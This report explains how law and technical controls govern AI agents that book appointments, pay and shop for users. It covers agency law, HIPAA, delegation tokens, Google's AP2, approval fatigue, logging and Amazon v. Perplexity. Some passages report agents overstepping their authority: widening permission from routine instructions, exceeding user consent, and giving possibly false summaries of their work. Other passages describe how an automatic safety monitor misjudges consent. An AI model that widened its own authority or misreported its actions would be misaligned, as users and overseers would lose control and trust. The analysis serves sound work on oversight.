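In rare cases, the law creates authority without the principal's consent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) calls this agency of necessity. If a flood threatens the sister's car and nobody can reach her, a person looking after it may be able to charge her for moving it to a garage.

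An agent's authority can end before the job is done. A woman who has asked her brother to sell her car can revoke his authority by telling him. It also lapses if he ought to realise that she no longer wants the sale, for example because she has written that she is coming home and will need to drive to work. But a buyer who hasn't heard about the change may still reasonably believe that the brother can sell the car, and could hold her to the deal.

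### When the agent is software

Software is not a person, so it doesn't fit the definition. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes a comment in the Restatement that a computer program can be neither a principal nor an agent. Kleinberger (2011) takes the same position in a textbook on agency law, even for a machine that serves as a go-between. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) emphasises that software, unlike a human agent, does not consent to work under the principal's control.

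One response is to treat the agent as a tool, so that a user who books an appointment through it has booked it herself, just as if she had used a phone. A federal appeals court treated an agent as a tool in an August 2026 ruling about access to websites. This view protects counterparties. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, principals who want to escape liability usually argue that there was no agency relationship or that the agent exceeded its authority. Neither argument helps a user if the law treats her agent as a tool.

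Unlike a phone, an agent may choose which clinic to book. The tool view counts everything the agent does as the user's own act, so it establishes who acted but not whether the act matched the request. If a user asks for a skin check and the agent books $900 of laser treatment, then under this view the user can complain only of a faulty product.

The other response is to apply agency law by analogy. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) argues that even written instructions never give the full scope of an agent's authority, because the agent has some discretion until it acts. Agency law already has a way to decide whether an act was within that scope when the principal didn't specify it. Underspecified requests raise the same question, and contract and product law are less help in answering it.

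*Governing AI Agents* cites two critics of the analogy. Bellia argues that the relationship between a bot and its supposed principal would be unrecognisable as agency. Bayern argues that agency law "needlessly complicates" the response to unexpected acts by algorithms and adds ambiguities. One such ambiguity is what the agent "reasonably believed", because a court can question the brother about the car but can't rely on a model's account of its own reasoning.

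A court could avoid that problem by asking what a competent human assistant would have understood from the same messages and records. This test keeps the useful part of actual authority without requiring anyone to establish what a model believes. It is also fair to the user, who can predict what a human assistant would understand much better than she can predict a model.

Apparent authority is harder to apply to AI agents because it depends on a third party believing that the agent has permission to act. When an agent fills in a clinic's web form in the user's name, the clinic thinks the patient is typing, so it forms no belief about an agent's permission. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) says it is uncertain how agency doctrine will adapt, and proposes that agents carry verifiable proof of who authorised them, which would reduce the need to rely on appearances.

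The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 fills part of the gap. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, a contract cannot be denied legal effect under the Act solely because an "electronic agent" helped form it, provided that the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The Act's definition of an electronic agent seems broad enough to cover today's AI agents, but it leaves courts the harder question of when an action is attributable to the user.

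Another law firm, Frankfurt Kurnit, expects that courts may also ask whether the user ratified a purchase afterwards. Under a strict reading of the doctrine, ratification would be hard to apply to software. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third Agency* describes a case about an unwanted advertising text, in which the court held that a company could not ratify the act of a sender who was neither its agent nor claiming to be. Software is never an agent in the strict sense, but it can present itself as one by writing "I am booking on behalf of a patient". A user who keeps the appointment would also struggle to argue that she never accepted the booking.

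*Governing AI Agents* suggests, as a compromise, that the case for applying agency law grows stronger as software becomes more autonomous. This accounts for the difference between an alarm clock and a dot. But it would be hard to apply in a dispute, because a clinic can't see how autonomous the software is, and the same agent may ask permission on one errand and not on the next.

It seems better to consider each relationship separately. The tool view usually gives a sensible result between the user and the clinic, because the clinic cannot know what the user told her agent. The analogy with a human assistant is more useful between the user and the provider, because they are arguing about whether the agent did what she asked.

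The two views conflict when the counterparty has reason to doubt the agent. Suppose an agent identifies itself, tells the clinic that the user wants a mole checked, and then orders $2,000 of cosmetic injections. Under agency law, the user would not be bound, because the clinic could not reasonably believe she had authorised the injections. Under a strict tool view, the order would be hers unless contract law's rules on mistake released her from it. Agency law gives the better answer here, since the clinic could have prevented the loss by asking one question.

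### Handing the errand to another agent

The brother might ask a dealer to sell the car for him. The dealer would then be a subagent, which the American Law Institute defines as someone an agent appoints to do part of the agent's job. The brother may appoint a subagent only if he has actual or apparent authority to do so, and he is responsible to his sister for what the dealer does.

A personal agent may also divide its work, with one model planning an errand and another operating the browser. If the same company runs both models and holds the user's data, this changes very little for her. But if her agent passes the dermatologist errand to another company's booking service, that company receives her details under its own terms, and she may never learn its name. She has probably authorised this for a restaurant table, where the agent has to give only a name and a time, but the agent shouldn't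 assume she has authorised it to share details about a changing mole.

An agent also can't give another agent more authority than it has. A user who permits a $50 deposit has not permitted her agent to let a second agent pay $100, and OpenAI's Model Spec also forbids this workaround. When the user withdraws her permission, every agent in the chain has to lose it. If she disconnects her main agent while a second one still has the clinic login, the second agent may keep acting for her.

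The agent's responsibility for its subagent is the one part of the rule that doesn't carry over to software at all. The nearest substitute would be to hold the first agent's provider responsible, since it chose or allowed the second agent.

### What "get me in with a dermatologist soon" permits

Suppose a user sends this request on a Monday, and her agent can reach her email, calendar, payment card and insurance details. The first opening is on Thursday afternoon, at a clinic outside her insurance network. The clinic takes a $50 deposit and has an online intake form. The slot clashes with a physiotherapy session, and she also has a check-up with her usual dermatologist in March.

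The user has expressly authorised a booking with a dermatologist. This implicitly authorises her agent to compare clinics and to give her name, date of birth and phone number when booking, since a clinic can't book an anonymous patient.

An agent asked to book a dermatologist appointment does not have the authority to cancel the user's physiotherapy session to make room for it. Cancelling would make Thursday possible, but the user may care more about her knee than about seeing a dermatologist on Thursday instead of Friday. It is less clear whether the agent may cancel her March check-up. Many people would drop it once they had an earlier appointment, but she might prefer to keep it and see a doctor who knows her skin. The agent can leave it in place for now and mention it when it reports back.

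If both doctors share a booking system that allows only one appointment per patient, the agent has to cancel the March appointment before it can book the Thursday one. Implied authority normally covers necessary steps, but this one is risky because another patient could take the Thursday slot between the cancellation and the booking, leaving the user with neither appointment.

"Soon" concerns time, so it is weak evidence of what she would pay. Suppose a visit costs her $40 inside the network and $350 outside it, and the first covered appointment is in three weeks. If she has used only covered doctors for years, a sensible assistant would not assume that she would pay an extra $310. If she has told the agent that the mole started bleeding last week, the assistant might assume she would. In either case, if the clinic allows free cancellation, the agent can hold the out-of-network appointment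 on Thursday without committing her to the price. It can book the visit, tell her the price at once and let her decide whether to keep it.

If a user asks her agent to book a clinic appointment and writes "it's about the mole on my back", the agent may give that as the reason for the visit on the clinic's form. It has much weaker grounds for adding something it found elsewhere, such as a photograph in her messages or last year's prescription for an antidepressant. The clinic might find either one useful, but the user didn't offer them for this purpose, and she can't take them back once the clinic has seen them.

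An agent might also notice that "rapidly changing mole" gets earlier appointments than "rash". If the user has a rash, her request for an appointment "soon" doesn't authorise the agent to lie for her. The false description would enter her medical record and could delay the appointment of a patient who does have a changing mole.

Whether the agent may pay the deposit depends on the terms and the alternatives. If every clinic in the city takes $50 and refunds it up to a day before the visit, paying is a normal part of getting an appointment. A non-refundable deposit is different, particularly if another clinic has a Friday slot that requires no deposit. The user's stored card lets the agent pay, and perhaps gives the clinic reason to think she agreed, but she may have stored it to buy groceries, so it doesn't settle whether the agent may pay.

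The agent can draft the factual parts of the intake form, such as her address and insurance number. Medical history needs more care. If the agent finds no mention of allergies in her email, it might enter "none", even though she may have allergies she never wrote about. A doctor could rely on that answer when prescribing.

The rest of the form may contain a promise to pay whatever the insurer doesn't, an agreement to settle disputes by arbitration, or consent to treatment. Under the Restatement, some acts can't be delegated, so an agent's performance of them doesn't count as the principal's. Consent to treatment is probably one of them, because it is meant to ensure that the patient, or someone with legal power to decide for her, understands the risks. If only a language model has read the form, a tick beside "I have read and understood this" is false. The agent should leave the signature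 to the user.

Hellman (2026) reports in *HHS Finalizes HIPAA Privacy Rule Changes* that, under a new federal rule, clinics will no longer have to ask patients to sign an acknowledgment that they received the clinic's privacy notice.

### Who may speak for a patient

That rule amends the regulations under HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, which covers clinics, insurers and the companies that handle health information for them. The same regulations determine who can stand in for a patient. The text in UNC School of Government's *HIPAA Personal Representative Rule* (2019) requires a clinic to treat someone as the patient, but only for information relevant to that role, if other law gives that person authority to make health care decisions for her. An archived official answer, *May personal representatives access health information*, adds that a power of attorney that doesn't cover health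 care isn't enough.

A personal agent therefore isn't a personal representative, because it isn't a person and a text message about a dermatologist doesn't grant a health care power of attorney. That status matters when somebody wants to exercise the patient's own rights over her records or make a medical decision for her. Booking an appointment doesn't require it, and a husband or a secretary can call the clinic to arrange one.

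Many clinics also have a patient portal, a website for reading test results, sending messages and booking visits. Portals often let a patient name a proxy, typically a relative or carer, who signs in with a separate account and may see only part of the record. An agent that signs in with the patient's password has the same access as the patient, and the clinic's log will show the agent's actions as the patient's. A proxy account for software, with permission to book visits but not to read test results, would suit the dermatologist errand much better.

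Some clinics take bookings only by phone, and an agent with its own number, as Instinct has, could call them. In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission decided in February 2024 that its rules on artificial and prerecorded voices also cover AI-generated voices. Those rules mainly address mass calls, and they require a message to begin by identifying whoever is responsible for the call. The receptionist would learn whose call it is, but not necessarily that a machine is speaking. By contrast, the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design systems that talk to people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.

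Telling people that they are dealing with an AI agent is courteous, and it also helps keep the agent within its authority. A clinic receptionist who thinks she is speaking to the patient may ask whether a mole has bled and record the agent's answer as the patient's own. If she knows the caller is software, she can book the appointment and save the medical questions for someone who can answer them.

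### Health records and consumer apps

Once the agent has sent "changing mole" to the clinic, that information is held both by the clinic and in the agent's memory. HIPAA protects the clinic's copy but generally not the agent's, because a consumer agent that the user chose for herself is neither a health provider nor working for one.

The same is true of records that the clinic sends to the agent. In guidance last reviewed in May 2025, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) explains that HIPAA's protections stop once such an app receives the information at the patient's direction. If the app later leaks it, the clinic isn't liable under HIPAA. If the clinic can readily produce the records in the form the app uses, it generally can't refuse to send them on the grounds that the app will share them for research or doesn't encrypt stored data. This changes if the clinic supplied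 the app, because the developer is then working on the clinic's behalf.

The user still has some protection. *Protecting Your Healthcare Data*, a notice from the insurer Sentara Health Plans, explains that most third-party apps fall under the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against certain unfair or misleading practices. Some states also have their own privacy laws. But a provider that openly reserves the right to use health details for advertising may not be misleading anyone, so the user has to read its terms.

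HHS published the new rule on 19 November 2026, and clinics have until 19 July 2027 to comply. According to Hellman, clinics will have 15 days to answer a patient's request for records, half the present limit, with one possible extension of up to 30 days. If they can readily do so, they must provide an electronic copy through a "personal health application", without charging for access that way.

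Pennic (2026), in *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*, reports that the term means consumer-directed apps that clinics, insurers and their contractors don't manage. The law firm Katten, commenting on the 2021 proposal in *HHS Proposes Significant Changes to the HIPAA Privacy Rule*, concluded that such an app would have no privacy or security duties under HIPAA. Patients will get records into apps faster, but the records will still lose HIPAA's protection when they arrive. Pennic's examples are dedicated health tools, so it is less clear whether a general agent such as Muse would count.

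A separate set of rules restricts information blocking, which means interfering with access to electronic health information. In December 2025, ONC, the federal office that oversees health-record technology, wrote that a practice that interferes with access by "agentic artificial intelligence" could break these rules, because the definition of information blocking doesn't depend on how someone seeks the information (*FAQ Topics*, 2025). The rules contain exceptions, so not every such practice would break them.

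ONC also proposed to write this into the regulations. *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* would have amended the definitions of "access" and "use" to include autonomous AI systems. The final version, published under the same title in October (ONC, 2026), does not change the information-blocking regulations. Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* that ONC delayed those decisions. The EHR Association (2026), which represents companies that make health-record software, welcomed the extra time. For now, agents' access to records depends on the general definition and the December answer.

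ONC also says in the final rule that it wants future connections to "move beyond read-only interactions". An agent might then be able to book or cancel appointments through the clinic's record system instead of clicking through its website.

The rules limit a clinic's power to keep an agent out, but they don't expand the agent's authority, which still comes from the user. An agent that needs an insurance number to book a skin check has no good reason to download fifteen years of records, even if the clinic would have to supply them.

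### Reversibility, cost, disclosure and novelty

The same considerations repeatedly determine the answer in these cases. They are good evidence of what a reasonable assistant would think the user wanted, though they aren't legal rules. The table gives a pair of actions for each one.

| Consideration | Probably within "get me in soon" | Probably beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| Can the user undo it? | Booking a slot she can cancel free until Wednesday | Giving up an appointment that took her four months to get |
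| What could it cost her? | A $40 visit to a doctor her insurance covers | A $350 visit to one it doesn't |
| Who learns something about her? | The clinic learns about the mole she mentioned | A colleague learns about it in a request to swap shifts |
| How new is it? | Using the clinic she went to last year | Sending medical details to a company she has never dealt with |

Disclosure deserves particular weight because it can't be undone. A clinic can refund a deposit, but a colleague who has been told about the user's mole will still know about it. Agents may overlook this because disclosure usually involves no payment and so doesn't trigger a payment confirmation.

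Cost and reversibility can partly offset each other. A $350 booking that the user can cancel for free is less serious than a $50 deposit she can't recover, if she reads the agent's message in time to cancel. Software can also enforce limits on both relatively easily, such as with a card that declines any payment above $50.

Whether an action is new depends on what the user has approved before. If she has approved the same $50 deposit at the same clinic three times, the agent has good reason to pay it a fourth time. Those approvals don't show that she would accept a $50 deposit elsewhere, or an $80 deposit at that clinic. Silence is even weaker evidence. If the agent once moved a meeting without asking and she didn't object, she may have been happy with the change or may not have noticed it.

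An agent that treats every unchallenged step as permission for a slightly larger one will gradually widen its own authority. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that its agents had sometimes treated routine instructions as wider permission than anyone had given them. People usually object when a person acting for them oversteps, but they may not object when an agent does, because they see only a short summary of its work.

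The agent could settle most of what Monday's request left open with one message. If cancelling is free and the deposit is refundable, it could book the Thursday slot and then write: "I booked Thursday at 2, but it costs $350 because the clinic is outside your insurance, and it clashes with physio. Should I keep it or book a covered appointment in three weeks?" The user can answer in a few words, and the agent will not have cancelled or signed anything, or told the clinic anything she hadn't already told it to say.

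## How can limits on an agent be written down and enforced?

If a user tells her agent not to cancel any appointments, it will probably obey, but it could still cancel one because the instruction is only text that the model reads along with everything else. Ignored instructions were among the most common complaints that Mittal and colleagues found on Reddit. A limit is more reliable when it is enforced by a system that the agent has to go through. If the clinic gives the agent a login that can't cancel appointments, any attempt to cancel one will fail.

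### Telling the model and restricting the system

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al.) compares two ways to let an agent buy a flight. The user can paste her card number into the conversation and tell the agent to keep to a budget, but this depends on the model following that instruction. Alternatively, a booking service can store the card and enforce a spending limit, which holds even if text on a web page misleads the agent.

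A user might want to limit the task ("book a dermatologist, but don't rearrange my week") or the resources the agent can use, such as accounts, files and tools. An ordinary program can enforce limits on resources, because someone can list the allowed resources in advance. Listing every action that might count as rearranging a week is much harder. South and colleagues therefore recommend using strict limits on resources as the foundation and adding instructions in plain language.

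Few people would write those limits in a formal language, so South and colleagues suggest that a model translate them from plain language. For example, the user writes "you can see my calendar and add to it, but leave my other appointments alone". The model turns this into a rule that allows reading and adding but not editing or deleting, the user checks the rule, and an ordinary program enforces it. The program would also enforce a mistranslated rule, and the paper leaves open how reliably models translate.

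### What a system can refuse

Read-only access stops an agent from changing an account, but the agent can still leak what it reads if it can also send email or fill in forms.

A $50 cap on each purchase lets an agent make ten $50 purchases, so the user also needs a cap on the total. Neither cap prevents losses that involve no payment. The Instinct user who lost a flight could have set a $1 cap and still lost it, because an agent can usually cancel a flight without charging a card.

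Some credentials permit only named actions, such as booking a clinic visit. These can be very precise, but the clinic has to offer them, with a separate permission for each action the user cares about. If the clinic treats "manage appointments" as one permission, any agent that can book visits can also cancel them.

An expiry date ends a permission even if the user forgets it. The agent needs permission for the Portland errand only until Friday. An agent watching for a cancelled slot with a dermatologist may need permission for three weeks, and the user might find an appointment herself in that time.

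Revocation ends a permission early, but it takes effect only once the service that accepts the credential receives notice of it. A service that checks the credential only when the agent signs in may let the agent continue until the credential expires. Shorter expiry times reduce this risk, but the user has to renew permissions more often.

Asking the user for confirmation lets her decide about an action when it comes up. South and colleagues suggest doing this for anything the rules neither allow nor forbid, so that she doesn't have to foresee every case. The limit is enforced only if the system holds the action until she answers, because an agent that is only instructed to ask first can fail to ask.

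### From the user's grant to the clinic's check

Many websites already use OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets a user give one service limited access to another without sharing her password. A calendar app can use it to read an itinerary from an airline, for example. The app receives a token, a piece of data that the airline's system accepts as proof of permission. South and colleagues extend this arrangement to agents. On the dermatologist errand, it would work like this:

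1. The user signs in with an identity provider, a service that vouches for who she is. It issues an ID token with information about her, as it already does for ordinary logins.
2. She registers her agent with the same identity provider, or the agent's provider does so automatically. This produces an agent ID token, which identifies that particular agent and can describe its abilities and limitations.
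3. She signs a delegation token that refers to the other two. It lists what the agent may do ("book one visit, no access to test results"), when the permission expires and where a service can check whether she has revoked it.
4. The agent presents the tokens to the clinic.
5. The clinic's system checks the signatures, confirms that the tokens belong together and are still valid, and compares the requested action with the list. It then books the visit or refuses.

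The clinic learns that it is dealing with software, who the software acts for, and what that person has allowed. The identity provider may learn which clinics she contacts, so the paper discusses an alternative in which the agent carries signed credentials and reveals only the facts each service needs.

The main obstacle is that the clinic has to build the check in step 5. Without that check, the agent goes back to using the patient's own login.

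Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, raise a different objection. A token's contents are fixed when it is issued, which is awkward if the agent later passes part of the task to another agent. Their framework keeps a live record of who has delegated what to whom, and checks it at every request. An agent can access a resource only if a chain of delegations leads back to a user who can access it, and only while the agent is working in a context that includes it. In their example, Bob lets an agent act for him for an hour. The agent can open a project folder that Bob can see, until the hour ends or someone removes the agent's session from the project.

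The framework distinguishes six types of delegation. The examples here are invented.

| Type | What it could mean for a medical appointment |
|---|---|
| Full | The agent can do anything the patient can do on the clinic's site |
| Scoped | It can book visits but not read test results |
| Conditional | It can book only at clinics her insurance covers |
| Temporal | Its permission ends on Friday evening |
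| Depth-bounded | It can book the visit itself but can't pass the job to another agent |
| Group | Both parents must approve before it books a visit for their child |

Depth-bounded delegation uses a number K to limit how many times agents may pass a permission on. With K = 0, the user's agent must do the job itself. With K = 1, it can use a booking service, but that service can't bring in another one. Permissions should also narrow at each step, so the booking service might receive the right to book but not to see the calendar. Somebody still has to define which permissions are narrower than others, because the ordering differs between a hospital and an airline.

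A live record makes revocation much easier. If the user removes the first link, every agent further along the chain loses access at its next request, unless it has permission by another route. This would stop a second agent from keeping the clinic login after she disconnects the first. However, Ibrahim and Li assume a central system that all the agents consult. A company can run one for its employees, but there is no similar system for an errand that involves an airline, a clinic and two providers. The paper's proofs and speed tests don't address how those businesses would come to share one.

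### One purchase under Google's Agent Payments Protocol

Payments are further along because card networks already connect shops that don't know each other. Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. In April 2026, it donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards, and released a version that lets agents make purchases while the user is away. PYMNTS reports that a FIDO working group will draw on both AP2 and a framework from Mastercard.

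AP2 relies on mandates, which are signed digital records of what a user has authorised an agent to buy or do. The shop reads a checkout mandate to see what the agent may buy, and the payment companies read a payment mandate to see what it may spend. Either kind can be open (it sets conditions) or closed (it covers one final purchase).

Suppose a user wants the nine o'clock nonstop to Portland, Oregon, but only if the fare falls from $164 to $140 or less, and she will be in meetings all day. Under the rules in AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* and the examples in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the purchase could go as follows:

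1. The agent repeats back what it thinks she wants. She approves it, with a fingerprint for instance, on a "trusted surface", a screen controlled by ordinary code with no language model involved.
2. The trusted surface signs two open mandates. One names the airline and the flight, and the other sets the card and the $140 limit. Both identify her agent by its public key, a number that others can use to check the agent's signature, so a different agent can't use the mandates.
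3. The fare falls to $136. The agent puts the ticket in a cart, and the airline signs a record of the cart and its price.
4. The agent signs closed mandates for that cart. They include a hash, a short code computed from the airline's record. Any change to the record would produce a different code.
5. The company that supplies her card credentials checks the payment mandates against her limit and issues a payment token.
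6. The airline compares the checkout mandates with the cart and her conditions, then starts the payment. Its payment processor checks that the token belongs to this purchase.
7. The airline and the processor return signed receipts.

If the fare had fallen only to $145, step 5 would have failed even if the model had treated $145 as close enough. The airline can also refuse to proceed until the user returns and confirms. When she is present from the start, she sees the final cart and approves it directly, though according to the specification, an ordinary online checkout often does this just as well.

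The mandates should expire as soon as the task allows, and those in the documentation's example last an hour. A user waiting for a fare to drop would need one that lasts longer.

AP2's standard condition for items is a list of exact products. The user can approve two particular flights, but she can't approve "anything at a sensible hour" unless somebody defines a new type of condition and the airline's software can evaluate it. Much of the vagueness in a request therefore has to be resolved before she signs.

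Another weakness is that a shopping agent could use one approval to buy two tickets. The specification treats the agent as a potential attacker, yet it relies on that agent to follow an instruction not to present another open mandate until a shop has rejected the last one. *Provable Authority* (2026), which proposes a rival protocol, cites work by Lan and colleagues that adds single-use enforcement to AP2.

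### Visa's card tokens and ChatGPT Wallet

A payment token is a substitute card number whose charges go to the real card. The card network can restrict a token to one agent, shop or purchase, so a thief can do much less with a stolen token than with a stolen card number. OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec* describes tokens that work once, up to a maximum amount and until an expiry time.

Visa and OpenAI announced in June 2026 that they would build Visa's payment tools into OpenAI's agents. Users could set spending caps, restrict which shops the agent could use and require approvals, according to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that the agent could potentially buy from any shop that takes Visa, but Visa told Global News that OpenAI would have to approve the shop.

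The first product came on 13 November. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) announces a wallet, built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, that requires a security check for every purchase. It works through dots and is available for now only to adults in the United States who subscribe to the expensive Pro plan. *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the steps. The user adds a card once. Before each purchase, she reviews the items, total and card, and approves with her face, a fingerprint or something similar. The card network then issues a token with its own security code and expiry date, and neither the agent nor the shop sees the real card number.

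This is stricter than an AP2 purchase made while the user is away. If the fare falls to $136 while she is in a meeting, the dot has to wait for her, and the fare may rise again. OpenAI seems to regard the arrangement as a starting point, as Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, quotes the company as expecting users to delegate more over time.

The wallet also protects only purchases, so emails, cancellations and medical forms need separate limits.

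### Approvals that nobody reads

A fingerprint is good evidence that the user approved a purchase, but much weaker evidence that she read what she was approving. The best published figures on this come from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, which by default used to ask before running commands or changing files. Users accepted 93% of its requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

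A high approval rate could mean that nearly all the commands were safe. To test whether people were paying attention, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks, and in each session it replaced one approval request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

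The testers risked nothing of their own in the practice environment, so the 13.6% probably understates how careful people are with their own money. That setting stayed the same throughout a session, so it doesn't explain the drop. Some of the drop may come from testers who clicked quickly all along and so got through more requests.

Anthropic reports that 62% of users had already turned off the permission checks at least once or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

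Users behaved very differently when Claude showed them a plan for the whole job, rejecting 39% of plans. They may have done so more often because they changed their minds than to avert a danger, but a rejection does suggest that the user read the plan. For the Portland errand, one message with the route, times, total price and cancellation terms is likely to get more attention than five separate requests. ChatGPT Wallet asks once per purchase, and few people buy things dozens of times a day, so the coding figures probably overstate the problem there. They would be a better guide to an agent that also asked about every email and calendar entry.

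Anthropic has replaced most of these requests with an automatic check called auto mode. It became the default in Claude Code on many plans in August 2026, and in October Anthropic announced that it would become the default in most Claude apps. A second model reviews actions that might do harm and blocks those it considers too risky. It sees the user's messages and the proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to allow an action. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

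Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the test with paid testers. It blocked 800 that a person had approved, while people blocked only six that it had allowed. This gap is too large to dismiss, even though Anthropic has an interest in agents that run longer without interruption.

The check did less well at judging consent. In an earlier Anthropic evaluation, the check missed 17% of 52 real cases where Claude had tried to go beyond what the user authorised. In most of the misses the researchers examined, the check identified the danger but counted weak evidence as the user's consent, such as a single earlier approval of something similar. An automatic check can cover questions that a spending cap can't, such as which appointment the user meant by "cancel my appointment", but it relies on a model to answer them and will sometimes be wrong.

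### What a signature proves

Suppose a user means Portland, Oregon, but her agent prepares a mandate for a flight to Portland, Maine. She glances at the price and approves. Every later check passes, because the airline, the price and the card all match what she signed. AP2's documentation promises "verifiable intent", but the specification doesn't cover how the agent works out what the user wants. Repeating the purchase back to her helps only if she can easily spot the mistake, which she may not if the message identifies the destination by a three-letter airport code.

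In one version of AP2, the agent's provider signs the mandate instead of the user. The provider's software obtains the user's approval and signs with the provider's key, which a shop can choose to trust. The mandate is then evidence of what the provider recorded, so its value in a dispute with the provider depends on how well the provider obtained and recorded that approval.

### What a log needs to contain

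Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one anyway. The shop has a record of the order from her account, the provider has her instruction, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but none connects the charge to the task. The shop accepted a token that she may have approved weeks earlier, and that token still allowed purchases after she had told the agent not to buy.

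The article sets five requirements for records that could settle such a dispute. The records must tie the user's account, the agent and the task together, state the limits for that task, link the steps of the transaction across companies, and show a check before each action. Anyone examining them must also be able to detect later changes. Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act, introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents to keep real-time records of what they do for users, but it doesn't expressly require a chain of evidence across the companies involved.

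For a disputed flight to Portland, a useful log would contain:

- the user's exact words, including any later messages, and when she sent them;
- the limits the agent derived from those words, and whether she approved them;
- what each confirmation displayed, and how she answered;
- every action, with its time, the agent that took it and the credential it used;
- the price and cancellation terms the airline showed at that moment;
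- the booking and payment references, so that an investigator can match the log to other companies' records.

AP2's mandates and receipts can supply much of the second half of this list, but they are weaker on the first half, where disputes about vague requests begin. Visa told Global News that, as with any other purchase, it will ask whether the customer intended an agent's purchase and whether the shop processed it correctly. The signed cart and receipts are good evidence of how the shop processed the purchase, but an investigator also needs the customer's conversation with the agent to establish what the customer intended.

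For the cancelled Instinct flight, the investigator would need the user's exact message and a record of the page where the agent clicked, which would show whether the airline had displayed the cost.

An ordinary program should log the agent's actions as it works, because the model's own summary may be false. Signatures can reveal whether someone changed an entry later, but not whether the program failed to record an action. Comparing logs can help reveal such omissions. If the airline has a record of a cancellation and the provider doesn't, the provider's log is incomplete.

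A complete log also contains private details about the user. For the dermatologist errand, it would include the mole, the insurance number and perhaps the messages where the agent found them. AP2 requires an agent to reveal only the parts of an open mandate that a company needs for its check. A provider could treat the rest of the log the same way. For example, it could give the card company a hash of the clinic's form and release the text only if the user disputes what the agent wrote there.

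## Can a website or airline refuse to deal with a user's agent?

A website can refuse to let an agent use its systems even when the user has authorised the agent to act for her. A signed mandate can show an airline exactly what she has authorised, but it doesn't oblige the airline to sell to her agent. Resy suspended a user's account over Instinct's flood of reservation attempts, although the user had given permission.

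The same split exists offline. A gym member can lend her brother her card, but the gym can still turn him away because the membership doesn't cover him. An agent is a harder case because the user is buying her own ticket from her own account, and software is only doing the clicking. The main American test of whether a website can shut out such software is Amazon's dispute with the search company Perplexity.

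### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an optional AI agent, the Assistant, which can shop on Amazon while the user is signed in. According to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a summary of the case by the law firm Ropes & Gray, Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not authorise the company's AI products to use its store. Browsers normally send each website a short text, called a user-agent string, that identifies the software. Perplexity declined to use one that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant.

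Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California statute. Another law firm's summary, Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, sets out what Amazon had to show under the federal law:

1. Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer.
2. It had no authorisation, or went beyond the authorisation it had.
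3. It obtained information by doing so.
4. The computer was one that the law protects.
5. The access caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

On 9 March 2026, the district court granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that barred the Assistant from Amazon while the case continued. The court thought Amazon would probably win because Amazon had not authorised the access, even if users had let the Assistant into their accounts.

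Perplexity appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and argued that Amazon's ban was meant to stifle AI rivals. Organisations supporting Perplexity included the American Civil Liberties Union, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Mozilla. Amazon called the Assistant "a textbook violation" of the law. Law360's *Amazon.com Services LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* reports that one judge at the 11 June hearing worried about the "unintended consequences" of upholding the order.

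On 4 August, the appeals court cancelled the injunction, and in September it refused to reconsider. In its August ruling, the court assessed only Amazon's chances of success on the evidence so far, and it sent the case back to the district court.

### Who entered Amazon's computers?

The appeals court decided the case on the first item in the list, so it did not have to settle whose permission counts. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer, and the court read "whoever" as a person and "access" as entering the computer system itself. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the court's conclusion that the Assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

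That rules out the Assistant, but it doesn't establish who used the tool. The statute's "whoever" includes companies, so Perplexity could have been the one accessing Amazon. The user asked for a product, while Perplexity's servers worked out how to find it. The court chose the user because of the route the data took:

1. The user asks the Assistant to find a suitcase on Amazon.
2. The Assistant takes screenshots of the browser on her computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
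3. The servers send back instructions for navigating the site.
4. Her browser follows them, sending its requests to Amazon from her computer.

Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's. This let the court distinguish its 2016 decision in *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which held Power Ventures liable under the CFAA. The company had its users' permission to act through their Facebook accounts, but the court ruled that this was not enough after Facebook told it to stop. In the August ruling, the court pointed out that Power Ventures' own systems had directly caused messages to be sent on Facebook. The 2016 decision also mostly concerned authorisation, and assumed without much analysis that the company had accessed Facebook's servers.

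*Power Ventures* therefore still stands. If a court finds that an agent's provider accessed the website, the website's refusal may well outweigh the user's permission, as the district court thought.

The court also discussed *Meta v. BrandTotal*, a case about a browser extension that collected data. The table compares the three cases with an agent that runs in the cloud.

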